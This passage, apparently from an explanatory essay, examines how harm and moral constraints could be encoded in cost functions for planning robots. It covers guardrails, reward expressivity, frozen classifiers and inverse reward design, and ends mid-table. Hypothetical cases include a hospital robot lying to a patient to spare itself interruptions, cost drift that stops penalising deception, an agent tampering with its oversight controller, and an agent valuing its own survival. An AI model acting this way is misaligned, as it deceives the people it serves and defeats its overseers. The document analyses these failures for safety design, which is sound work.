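U is how well off the person is. Because of the maximum, patients who gain from a treatment do not cancel out those who lose. If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it.

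If H were "the patient dies", the Scientist AI guardrail would allow both treatments, because either one lowers the risk of death from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. The rule compares only total risks, not which patients would die. Designers could try defining H as "a patient dies who would have lived untreated", but survival statistics alone cannot establish how often that happens, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. The Predictor would therefore need a good causal model of the disease.

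Richens and colleagues multiply harm by a weight and subtract it from the ordinary measure of how well off people are. They applied this method to a model, built from clinical trial data, of the drug aripiprazole. With a weight of 100, the best daily dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. A dose somewhat lower than the standard best dose could reduce the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

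They also prove a result about *factual objectives*, which depend on the action, the circumstances and the outcome but not on what would have happened otherwise. A cost on predicted states, like LeCun's, is a factual objective. Under mild conditions, for every factual objective there is some change in the environment after which the best-scoring action is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would do at least as much good on average with less harm. Retraining in the new environment does not help unless somebody also changes the objective.

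With the two treatments, for example, a designer could add a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, and the system would then choose treatment 1. But at another hospital the effects might be reversed, so that treatment 1 kills a fifth of patients and treatment 2 kills nobody. Both survival rates would still be 80 per cent, so the penalty would still lead the system to choose treatment 1. The theorem proves only that such a change exists, not that a hospital is likely to encounter it.

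Beckers and colleagues give a case in which comparing outcomes seems to miss a harm. A military drone detects two camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them all, but the drone can't tell which is which. It bombs one camp to give the refugees a chance of surviving, but hits theirs. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing doesn't count as a harm under a simple comparison with doing nothing, though most people would say it harmed them.

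On the causal account, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome worse than a default level of well-being. To test for causation, we may hold some of the other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold that fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them. The Scientist AI guardrail would give the same answer as the simple comparison. If H were "the refugees die", it would allow the drone to bomb them even if the Predictor could identify each camp with certainty, since their deaths were certain either way.

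Richens and colleagues have a more complicated version of their definition for cases where the path to an outcome matters. They object that the causal account classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses the same idea of causation as that account to measure how much harm an event does. A guardrail would need such a measure to weigh one harm against another.

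Both definitions still need someone to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because a diagnostic system missed an operable tumour. The family compares the system's result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the fair comparison is with other results of using it. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and think their definition has the advantage of making that disagreement explicit.

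## What must a cost function contain to express a moral constraint?

After a hospital defines harm, an engineer still has to turn the definition into a rule that a planner can follow. Many moral rules are *constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals, no matter how good the result would be. For instance, a hospital might hold that its robot must not endanger a patient to save time, however much time it would save.

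A weighted penalty can't express an absolute constraint, because a long enough delay outweighs any finite penalty. In the earlier two-route example, a weight of 5 on near passes no longer protects the patient if the clear route takes 120 seconds. That route costs 12, while the 40-second route past her costs 4 + 5 = 9.

### Firmer rules

A *hard constraint* removes the forbidden plans before the planner compares the rest. If T is the task cost of a plan and N is the number of near passes in it, the planner has to

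minimise T, subject to N = 0

*Lexicographic order* ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The planner chooses the plan with the fewest near passes and uses time only to break ties.

A *constrained Markov decision process* limits an average. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a reward or cost at every step. The constrained version adds a limit, d, on the expected total of a second cost:

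minimise E[T], subject to E[N] ≤ d

The limits on total safety cost described earlier for SafeDreamer are of this kind. If d is 0.01 per trip, the best policy takes the short route on one trip in 100, picked at random, and the clear route on the rest, because that uses up the allowance.

The rules differ most when every plan breaks them. Suppose somebody locks the clear route while the robot is standing in front of a fire door, so it can't stay there. Of the two remaining routes, one takes 40 seconds and passes too close to one patient, and the other takes 20 seconds and passes too close to three.

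| Rule | Clear route open (120 seconds) | Clear route locked |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a weight of 5 | One near pass | One near pass (cost 9 against 17) |
| Hard constraint | Clear route | No plan |
| Lexicographic order | Clear route | One near pass |
| Constrained process, d = 0.01 | Clear route on 99 trips in 100 | No policy meets the limit |

A hard constraint is the simplest way to write an absolute rule, but it leaves the robot in front of the fire door with no permitted action, so the designers need another rule for emergencies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a constrained objective that includes such a rule. It ranks policies that miss the limit only by how close they come to it, ignoring the task. The robot would then take the route with one near pass, even if it took an hour.

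Lexicographic order also handles the locked route, but it can give too much importance to tiny differences. If the guardrail measures distance instead of counting near passes, two plans will almost never tie, and the robot will make a ten-minute detour to pass a patient at 201 centimetres instead of 200. Designers can prevent this by treating all distances above, say, one metre as equal, but they then have to choose that distance, much as they had to choose the weight.

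### Why a very large weight is not enough

A weight of 1,000 would keep the robot on the clear route in any building of ordinary size, so it may seem a good substitute for a firm rule. But it can still rank worse behaviour above better. Suppose one robot always takes a roundabout route that is clear and lasts 200 seconds. Another takes the clear 120-second route on 199 trips out of 200 and the short route past the patient on the other one. Lexicographic order ranks the roundabout robot higher because it never has a near pass. With a weight of 1,000, the average costs are

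roundabout robot: 20

other robot: 0.995 × 12 + 0.005 × (4 + 1,000) ≈ 17

so the penalty favours the robot that sometimes endangers the patient. A weight of 10,000 corrects this case, but then a robot with a near pass on one trip in 2,000 has an average cost of about 17 and beats the roundabout robot again.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. A single *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, can replace several separate objectives only if the combined objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Lexicographic and constrained objectives don't meet this condition except in trivial cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint.

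The proof requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If designers cared only about the best policy and could fully specify it in advance, some Markov reward would always rank it first. Skalse and Abate reply that systems in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. LeWorldModel is a fair example, since its success depended heavily on the search method.

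### What a single state leaves out

LeCun's cost function scores each predicted state separately and adds up the scores. This detects a robot passing too close to a patient, because the distance is too small in at least one state, but many other wrongs aren't visible in any single state.

Suppose the robot tells a patient at two o'clock that it will bring her glasses by three. At three it is recharging in the pharmacy, a state that seems harmless unless one knows about the promise. Or suppose it pushes a patient in a wheelchair to the day room. She ends up there whether she asked to go or refused.

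Lying poses the same difficulty. If the robot tells a nurse that the insulin has left the pharmacy when it hasn't, the robot could be lying or repeating a mistaken log entry in good faith. A cost function that penalizes only her false belief assigns the same cost in both cases.

Killing and letting die can also lead to the same state. If a patient dies when their oxygen fails, the robot may have driven over the tube, or it may have been taking the spare cylinder to someone else. Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters in itself, but a designer who thinks it does needs a cost function that depends on what the robot did as well as on the outcome.

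Including the current action in the cost helps with the oxygen tube but not with the promise, because the relevant event for the promise happened an hour ago.

### One dose a day

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some rules about behaviour cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. The same is true of costs. In one of the paper's examples, which has two states and two actions, the rule is that the agent must take a different action in each state.

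Suppose a hospital patient needs one dose of a drug today, and a robot visits her at noon and at six. On each visit it either delivers a dose or doesn't. The state includes the time but not whether she has already had the drug. Let n₁ be the cost of delivering at noon and n₀ the cost of not delivering then, and let s₁ and s₀ be the corresponding costs at six.

| Plan | Cost | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
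| Deliver at noon only | n₁ + s₀ | Yes |
| Deliver at six only | n₀ + s₁ | Yes |
| Deliver twice | n₁ + s₁ | No |
| Never deliver | n₀ + s₀ | No |

The costs of the two acceptable plans add up to n₁ + s₀ + n₀ + s₁, and so do the costs of the two unacceptable plans. So no choice of numbers can give both acceptable plans lower costs than both unacceptable ones. The designers could require a dose at noon, but they couldn't allow a dose at either time while forbidding an overdose and a missed dose.

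The designers can fix this by adding the relevant history to the state. If the state also includes whether the patient has had today's dose, they can assign a cost of 1 to delivering a second dose and a cost of 1 to leaving at six when she has had none. Both acceptable plans then have a cost of 0, and both unacceptable ones have a cost of 1.

Promises, refusals and earlier statements need similar treatment, but the robot can't keep a separate cost for every possible history. With ten possible events at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. Abel and colleagues mention this growth as a reason to doubt that an agent could learn rewards based on full histories. Designers therefore have to decide what the robot will remember, which is partly a moral decision because a robot that doesn't record refusals can't respect them later.

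Abel and colleagues also checked whether inexpressible rules are common. They generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each measurement. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward that made all the acceptable policies best. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies within a set became less alike. The problem therefore isn't confined to one contrived example, but because the sets were random and didn't represent moral rules, we can infer little about how often a hospital would meet it.

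"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But the algorithms need a complete description of the environment, and even if a rule can be expressed as a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. This is a problem for LeCun's intrinsic cost, because designers would have to freeze it before they knew every building the robot might work in.

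Designers can also keep the objectives separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For the daily dose, designers would only need to count deliveries and set two limits, at least one and at most one.

### What might have happened, and why

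Some rules concern what is possible, whether or not it ever happens. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state. A hospital might require that a patient can always send the robot away, even if she never wants to. Designers could write a reward that has the right effect in any one known environment by listing the states in which she can send the robot away, but no ordinary reward expresses the rule in every environment.

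A planning robot is better equipped to follow this rule than most reinforcement learners because its world model could predict whether the patient would still be able to reach the button. But LeCun's cost takes only a predicted state as its input. To enforce the rule, it would also need the world model's predictions of what would follow from actions that nobody is planning to take.

A cost function also cannot rank agents by what they would do in circumstances that never arise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. Similarly, if two robots differ only in that one would help a patient in a fire and the other would abandon her, they have the same cost as long as the planner predicts no fire.

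Even a full record of actions and their effects can leave out intention. Suppose the robot stops in a doorway and a nurse misses the lift. It may have stopped because its battery was low, or to make her miss the lift so that it could ride alone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers several accounts of what makes an action intentional. On one, the robot delays the nurse intentionally if its plan would not be fully carried out unless she was delayed.

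Engineers could test this more directly on a planner than on a person, by removing the nurse's delay from the predicted future and checking whether the plan still worked. The plan to save the battery would still work without the delay, but the plan to get the lift would fail.

However, the result depends on how the designers describe the harm. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he didn't intend to harm *innocent* people, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Similarly, someone could claim that the robot's plan required an empty lift but not a delayed nurse. Huemer expects defenders of the rule against intentional harm to reject the pilot's excuse, and they are surely right to, but the designers would have to build that judgment into the test.

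### One lie to prevent five

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). He contrasts this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize violations no matter who commits them. The two views conflict when an agent could commit one violation to prevent more by others.

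Suppose five other delivery robots are about to tell five nurses, falsely, that their late medicines are on the way. Our robot could prevent this by sending the control room one false report of a fault, which would stop the whole fleet. The two ways of counting lies give these costs:

| What the cost counts | Our robot lies | Our robot stays honest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's lies | 1 | 5 | Lie |
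| Our robot's own lies | 1 | 0 | Stay honest |

A cost function that counts only the robot's own lies isn't quite enough for a side constraint. Suppose a software fault will make our robot tell five lies tomorrow unless it lies once today to get a technician to come. A planner that adds up the robot's lies over both days will choose to lie today. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* tests a constraint by whether it forbids an action even when that action would prevent several future actions of the same type. To pass, the cost function would have to treat the lie the robot is choosing now differently from its later lies.

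A rule that forbids the robot to lie, even to prevent five other lies, leaves more nurses deceived, so it needs some defence. One possible defence is that each person has a claim to honesty from whoever is speaking to her, and the robot can't satisfy that claim by preventing lies elsewhere. A practical argument is that the robot can usually be sure its own report is false, but can only predict the five lies it would prevent. If it may lie whenever it predicts a good enough result, a mistake in its world model can permit a lie.

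### Rewriting duties as goals

Some philosophers think a suitable goal can express any duty. They call the method *consequentializing*, after consequentialism, the view that an action is right if its outcome is the best available. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's advice to take the features of an action that a moral theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* translates an absolute ban on lying in a similar way, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies.

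A cost function for a moral constraint is an attempt to restate a moral theory in software. The restatement only has to permit and forbid the same actions as the theory, which is also all an engineer needs. It doesn't have to preserve the theory's reasons.

Brown argues that the method has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that one ranking of possible worlds, from worst to best, determines what every agent may do in every situation. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions. For each condition, he gives familiar theories that fail it.

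One condition is that, under the theory, the right choice from a given set of outcomes must be the same for every agent. Side constraints violate this condition. Suppose the choice is between a world where only Anna lies and a world where only Ben lies. Under a constraint against lying, Anna should choose the world where Ben lies, and Ben should choose the world where Anna lies. No single ranking of the two worlds can produce both choices.

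An obvious response is to give Anna and Ben separate rankings. Brown objects that there would then be no single good that everyone should maximise. This may matter for what philosophers can properly call consequentialism, but it need not be a problem for an engineer, who can give each robot its own cost function.

Every situation must also contain at least one permitted option. Suppose the robot has promised two patients on different floors that it will be with them at three. If breaking a promise is always wrong, anything it does is wrong. Minimising a cost function will still select the lowest-cost plan, but the result won't show that the plan breaks a duty. Brown finds it implausible that such dilemmas exist. Designers who are less sure could have the robot report any duty its chosen plan breaks, so that someone can apologise to the patient.

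The last condition rules out many theories that permit any option that is good enough. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option producing at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best one available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 60 units, the first two are permitted. If a 120-unit option replaces the 60-unit one, the minimum rises to 96, so the 100-unit option is still permitted but the 80-unit one isn't. No fixed ranking can give both results, because it would have to rank the 100-unit and 80-unit options equally in the first case and the 100-unit option higher in the second.

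A planner could follow the 80 per cent rule if its designers let which options are permitted depend on the alternatives, but it would then no longer be minimising a fixed cost on outcomes. Brown's result therefore shows only that a number attached to each outcome can't express some such theories, not that a machine can't follow them.

### A 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the robot knows whether a plan breaks a rule, but usually it will have only a probability. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) argues that this uncertainty is a problem for absolute prohibitions. In its example, as Huemer describes it, somebody could save several people by killing a skier who threatens their lives, but doesn't know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose.

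Suppose the hospital absolutely forbids the robot to hit a patient, and the next trip has a 1 per cent chance of a collision. Huemer distinguishes three possible views:

- *Any chance at all forbids the trip.* Almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any rule, so the robot could do practically nothing. An infinite penalty is no better, because even a one-in-a-million chance makes the expected cost infinite, and the planner can't tell a careful trip from a reckless one.
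- *Only certainty forbids the trip.* The rule would then almost never apply.
- *A chance above some threshold forbids the trip.* This is the natural choice for an engineer, who can add it as a hard constraint.

A risk threshold, such as the one in Scientist AI's guardrail, can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. If the threshold is 1 per cent and each of two trips carries an independent risk of 0.9 per cent, the robot may make either trip but not both, because the combined risk is about 1.8 per cent. Huemer argues that if each of two actions is right whether or not one does the other, then doing both must be right, and a threshold violates this principle.

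Designers could reply by limiting the total risk, as Bengio and colleagues propose for a whole deployment of Scientist AI. Huemer objects that, under such a limit, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might need 99 per cent certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95. Similarly, a robot that had used up its risk allowance in the morning would have to stop, while an identical robot with some allowance left could make the same trip.

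Another reply is to limit the risk to each person, so that trips past different patients don't add up. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in several ways, with a limit of 10 per cent on the risk to any innocent person. The limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent. It allows destroying one of ten cities at random, because each of the ten million people in those cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying, although the attack is certain to kill a million of them.

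Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. An option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping an absolute promise has the highest possible value and breaking one has the lowest. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. With an even chance that you promised, the options compare like this:

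| Chance of a value of at least | 5 | 20 | The highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates the game. If the chance that you promised falls below a half, the game becomes more likely to reach 20, so painting no longer dominates. The 50 per cent threshold therefore comes from the structure of the choice. But it is much too lenient for a hospital, since this argument alone wouldn't rule out a trip with a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone. Tarsney also calls his own answer to the problem of combined risks intuitively imperfect.

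Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives outcomes a "duty value", removes any action whose expected duty value is too low, and then picks the remaining action with the highest expected value. This rule closely resembles a constrained Markov decision process. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, keeps the right not to be put at risk but proposes a different way to judge how risky an action is.

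Huemer prefers to give up absolute rules. If a violation has a large but finite weight W, then a probability p of that violation has a weight of p × W. With a weight of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of a collision adds a penalty of 10, the same as 100 seconds of delay. This treats small risks consistently and needs no threshold, but it is still a weighted penalty, so a long enough delay will outweigh it. Tarsney objects that such approaches give up most of what was distinctive about duty-based ethics. For a hospital, the most workable compromise is probably a large finite weight for ordinary risks and a hard limit on high ones, even though the limit will sometimes give odd results when risks combine.

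Designers who want an agent to be more cautious than one that minimizes average cost can't simply build that caution into the cost of each state. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard forms of risk aversion over all possible sequences of events, at least when the agent doesn't discount later rewards too steeply. The caution has to come from how the agent combines the predicted costs, as in LeCun's options of adding the variance or planning for the worst case.

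Finally, the robot may know all the facts and still be unsure whether a rule applies. In another of Tarsney's examples, a man in hospital on a strong painkiller promises to help his friend, and it is unclear whether the promise binds him. The robot would face a similar question if a patient on the same drug agreed to let it wheel her to a scan.

One approach, discussed in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each moral view's assessment of an action by the probability that the view is correct. Absolute rules cause trouble here too. If a view with a 1 per cent probability assigns an infinite cost to moving the patient, its share of the average is still infinite and outweighs all the others.

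### What the cost has to represent

Whoever supplies the moral content, the cost function and the state it scores need a place for each of these:

1. Acts: what the robot itself does, separately from what happens around it.
2. History: earlier promises, statements, doses and refusals that affect whether an act is permissible now.
3. Intention: whether the plan depends on a harm or merely has it as a side effect, and under which description of the harm.
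4. Other agents' consent: who agreed to what, whether they understood it, and whether they can still change their minds.
5. Risk: the probability of a violation, with a rule for combining risks across actions and across people.
6. Conflicts between duties: which duty gives way, by how much, and what the robot should do when every plan breaks one.
7. Moral uncertainty: how likely it is that a disputed rule applies, and how much a view that is probably wrong should count.

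## Who or what would supply the moral content of the cost?

A cost function can include consent, history and intention without specifying what counts as consent. This moral content could come from engineers who write code, people who label examples, people whose behaviour or instructions the machine interprets, a language model that reads written principles, or a formal specification that software checks.

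To enforce the rule "do not deceive the patient", a cost function needs to represent what the patient will believe, which no sensor measures. For example, a patient might ask a hospital robot whether her insulin is on its way when the tray is still in the pharmacy. If the robot says the tray has left, she will stop pressing the call button, which spares the robot an interruption. To penalise this plan, the cost function needs to include where the tray is (which a camera can detect), what the robot estimates to be true, and what the patient will believe after the robot speaks.

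### Rules written in code

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers routinely write safety rules for automated controllers. Typical rules keep a robot from colliding with things or keep a drone inside a safe region. People specify the whole formula, and any learned parts only supply measurements for it.

For deception, an engineer might start by penalising statements that the robot considers unlikely. If P is the robot's probability that the tray has left, the penalty for saying it has left could be 1 − P. With P at 0.05, the penalty for the lie is 0.95. But the robot could avoid this penalty by saying "Your insulin is packed and I'm fully charged", which is true and leaves much the same impression.

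So the engineer might score the patient's belief instead. Let b be how strongly she believes that the tray has left, from 0 to 1. The cost is how much further from the robot's own estimate the conversation leaves her:

D = (b_after − P)² − (b_before − P)²

Suppose she starts at 0.5:

| What happens | Her belief afterwards | D |
|---|---|---|
| The robot says the tray has left | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| It says the insulin is packed and it is charged | 0.8 | 0.36 |
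| It says the tray is still in the pharmacy | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| It says the same, but she mishears | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| It says the tray has left, but she doesn't believe it | 0.5 | 0 |

The formula handles the first three cases sensibly and the last two badly. It gives a robot that mumbled the truth the same score as one that lied, and it assigns zero cost to a lie that fails. Adding the first formula to the second would help, but a network would still have to be trained to infer b, the patient's belief, from the world model's representation. The probes in the LeWorldModel experiments could recover a cube's position but hardly its orientation, and a belief is much harder to observe.

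For similar reasons, Dalrymple and colleagues expect trouble with rules against lying. People dispute the borderline cases of words like "harm", and a rule about what an AI believes requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. Hand-written code's good record with distances and voltages is little evidence that it would work for deception.

### A classifier trained on labels and then frozen

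Designers can collect examples instead. They record conversations between robots and patients, ask people to label those in which the robot deceived someone, and train a network to predict those labels from the world model's representation. Then they freeze the network and use it as a cost term. People choose the examples, the labellers and the instructions, and the network learns from the labels which conversations count as deceptive.

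The labellers can mark only what they can see. Suppose that in two recordings the robot wrongly tells a patient that her insulin has left. In one, it was repeating a mistaken log entry. In the other, it had estimated that the tray hadn't moved. The videos look the same, so the labellers would need a record of the robot's estimate to tell the cases apart, and the network would need that estimate as an input.

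Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and critic of LeCun's paper, imagined a similar frozen classifier for kindness and raised a related difficulty. A person can be physically comfortable but psychologically distressed, so the right label depends on which of these states the machine's representation is about, and people can't easily tell.

The best recent evidence for labelled costs is a 2025 experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which labelled images of spilled sweets helped a robot arm spill far fewer. But anyone can see a spill on a table. The team collected 150 examples of spills, and to collect as many examples of deception, a hospital would have to deceive 150 patients or hire actors, who would know they were being lied to.

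### When a frozen cost changes its meaning

Freezing a classifier keeps its arithmetic constant, but the meaning of its inputs can still change. Suppose the world model summarises a scene in two numbers. The first tracks how firmly the patient believes her insulin has left the pharmacy, and the second tracks how noisy the ward is. Whenever the tray is still in the pharmacy, the frozen cost equals the first number. If engineers retrain the world model on another year of data and the two numbers swap places, the cost in that situation will track ward noise instead of the patient's belief.

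| Scene, with the tray still in the pharmacy | Before retraining | Cost | After retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled patient, quiet ward | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Correctly informed patient, noisy ward | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

The robot now incurs almost no cost for misleading patients on quiet wards, and it avoids honest conversations on noisy ones, although nobody has changed the cost function. Training the world model to predict accurately wouldn't prevent this, because if the representation and the predictor both swap the numbers, the distance between the predicted and the actual representation stays the same. A complete swap is unlikely when retraining starts from the old weights. The numbers' meanings would more probably shift gradually, which is harder to notice.

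A cost that reads a battery meter or a laser rangefinder is safe from this, because retraining the world model doesn't alter the instrument.

Byrnes asked how LeCun's intrinsic cost could be immutable if the representations it takes as input keep changing. Roman Leventov, who has proposed several changes to LeCun's design, replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that an "immutable" module is one that people update very slowly and cautiously, between versions of the system. The upper levels of the world model could also learn slowly, perhaps hardly changing in five years, so that the cost terms and people's understanding of the machine keep up. That would protect the cost, but a robot whose high-level model of the world is five years old will have trouble in a hospital that changes its equipment and procedures every year.

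V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the problem differently, because its developers froze the image network before training the predictor. Engineers could also keep a library of labelled scenes and run the frozen cost on it after every retraining. If the scores changed, the engineers would have to refit the classifier, so it would no longer be immutable.

An immutable cost can also be learned. A formula for distance can be both immutable and unlearned, but a frozen deception classifier gets its content from data, just as fine-tuned values do. LeCun's worry about drift is a reason to freeze a cost whether people wrote it or a network learned it, but it isn't evidence that the frozen content is right. If the labellers never saw a misleading half-truth, the classifier may let half-truths through for as long as the robot runs.

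A frozen classifier still has one advantage over fine-tuned values. It is a separate component, so training the robot to deliver faster won't change the classifier's weights.

### Objectives inferred from people

A machine could also infer what people want from what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes recorded behaviour, say a month of nurses talking to patients, and looks for an objective that would explain it. The machine learns the objective after people choose whose behaviour to record, which objectives to consider, and how to model human error. To learn a rule against deception, it would need cases in which a nurse could have gained by misleading a patient but told the truth.

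Even those cases may fit several objectives. If patients on the ward always discover a lie within the hour, nurses who care about honesty and nurses who fear complaints will behave identically, and a million more recordings from that ward won't show which motive is at work. A robot that learned only to avoid complaints might lie to a patient who would go home before finding out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data leave this sort of ambiguity even in unlimited supply. They add that people usually can't interpret the learned objective, and that many of the methods are highly sensitive to their assumptions about the data. When a nurse tells a patient with dementia that her late husband is at work, the method has to treat this as a mistake, an exception, or a sign that comfort matters more than honesty.

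*Inverse reward design* applies the same reasoning to instructions. It treats the cost that designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. Suppose they wrote "do not contradict the pharmacy log" and tested the robot on wards where the log was always right. They may have meant exactly that, or they may have meant "do not leave the patient with a false belief", and the tests fit both. On a new ward, the log shows that the tray has left, but the robot's camera shows it on the shelf. Say that each reading is 50 per cent likely, breaking the intended rule costs 10, and a short delay costs 1:

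- If the robot repeats the log, it breaks the second rule, for an average cost of 5.
- If it reports what the camera shows, it breaks the first rule, also for an average cost of 5.
- If it asks the pharmacist to correct the log before it answers, it breaks neither rule and pays 1 for the delay.

The robot asks the pharmacist, whereas a robot that took its instructions literally would have repeated the log. But designers still have to choose the candidate rules, and the method helps only if the intended rule is among them.

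Dalrymple and colleagues describe an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game in which a human and an AI share one objective, but only the human knows what it is. The AI therefore does best by paying attention to the human, and good strategies include asking questions.

Suppose the robot is 70 per cent sure that the patient wants to hear about delays. Telling a patient who would rather not know costs 4, keeping quiet with one who does want to know costs 6, and asking her preference costs 1. Telling her has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, keeping quiet has an expected cost of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and asking has the lowest cost, at 1. If the robot were 90 per cent sure, telling her would have an expected cost of only 0.4, so it would tell her without asking. A robot that is confident for bad reasons will therefore stop asking too early.

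In an assistance game, it also matters whose preferences the AI is meant to satisfy. If they are the nurse's, misleading the patient counts only as much as the nurse minds it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that assistance games share many of the problems of learning objectives from data, since the AI still needs a model of how the person's behaviour reflects her preferences.

### A language model as the judge

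A language model can apply a principle that nobody has turned into a formula. The planner would translate each predicted state into words, and the language model would score that description against written principles such as "do not deceive the patient". People write the principles and choose the model, which has learned what the words mean, including much about half-truths, sarcasm and tact that no engineer would think to write down.

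The judge's verdict depends much on how the translator describes the predicted state. The same state could be described as "The robot reassures the patient about her insulin" or "The robot tells the patient her insulin has left, although the tray is on the shelf", and a sensible judge would pass the first and reject the second. So the translator has to report the patient's belief and the facts that make it false, and it faces the same difficulty as the classifier in extracting both from the representation.

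Potash (2026) found that the best language models give nearly consistent probabilities, which is somewhat encouraging for using them to score plans, but a model can be consistently wrong about what counts as deception. The model's interpretation of the principles also comes from pretraining and fine-tuning, so designers who chose an explicit cost because they distrusted fine-tuned values would be relying on those values to score every plan.

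### Leventov's proposals

In May 2023, Leventov made two proposals for aligning a LeCun-style agent. The first, in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, adds an "Altruism Controller" to the cost module. The controller keeps statistics on how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from instrumental gains such as power and resources. Instrumental gains normally dominate when a robot opens a cupboard, but concern for people should dominate when it plans a day. If a plan is unusually self-serving for its context, the controller makes the agent think again at a higher level or resets the part that proposes actions. In our example, it might detect that the false reassurance scores well mainly because it saves the robot an interruption, but it would miss a lie told to make the patient feel better.

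Leventov also suggested adding trained critics to judge whether a plan shows good ethics, epistemology, game theory and so on. He conceded that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, and he wasn't sure whether a network could learn whole disciplines from labelled examples. Byrnes replied that even if only one opinionated person's views counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

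Leventov made the second proposal in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*. A powerful language model drafts a plan for a described situation. It then rereads the plan alongside each of a set of approved textbooks on ethics, rationality, physics and other subjects, and revises it until none of them leads to further changes. The finished plans are used to train the planning agent to produce plans in its own internal representation, together with explanations in words. Earlier drafts can serve as examples of what to avoid.

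This agent has no cost module, because training on the plans replaces it. Leventov considered this an advantage. LeCun adds the intrinsic and trainable costs, so if the agent's own destruction has an infinite cost, no benefit to other people could justify the agent sacrificing itself. An ethics textbook can explain how to properly weigh the agent's survival against the benefit to others.

The drawback is that the agent's values are no longer in an explicit objective. Engineers could read the textbook's chapter on deception, but they couldn't find or raise the agent's cost for deceiving a patient. Leventov acknowledged that the method assumes somebody has already built an aligned language model, which may seem only to move the difficulty into that model. He also thought that training the agent might cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model, and that developers would have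 to keep the language model to train later versions.

A reader asked why anyone with an aligned language model would use it to train a less interpretable agent. Leventov denied that the agent would be less interpretable but agreed there was little reason to build it. He thought the idea might become interesting if language models turned out to work well and need better grounding in sensory experience, a combination he considered rather unlikely.

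### A specification and a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. A specification can refer to sequences of events and to what would have happened otherwise, which an ordinary reward usually can't express. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards.

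The team ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 is having none. Applied to our rule, the others would look roughly like this:

| Level | Kind of specification | The rule against deception |
|---|---|---|
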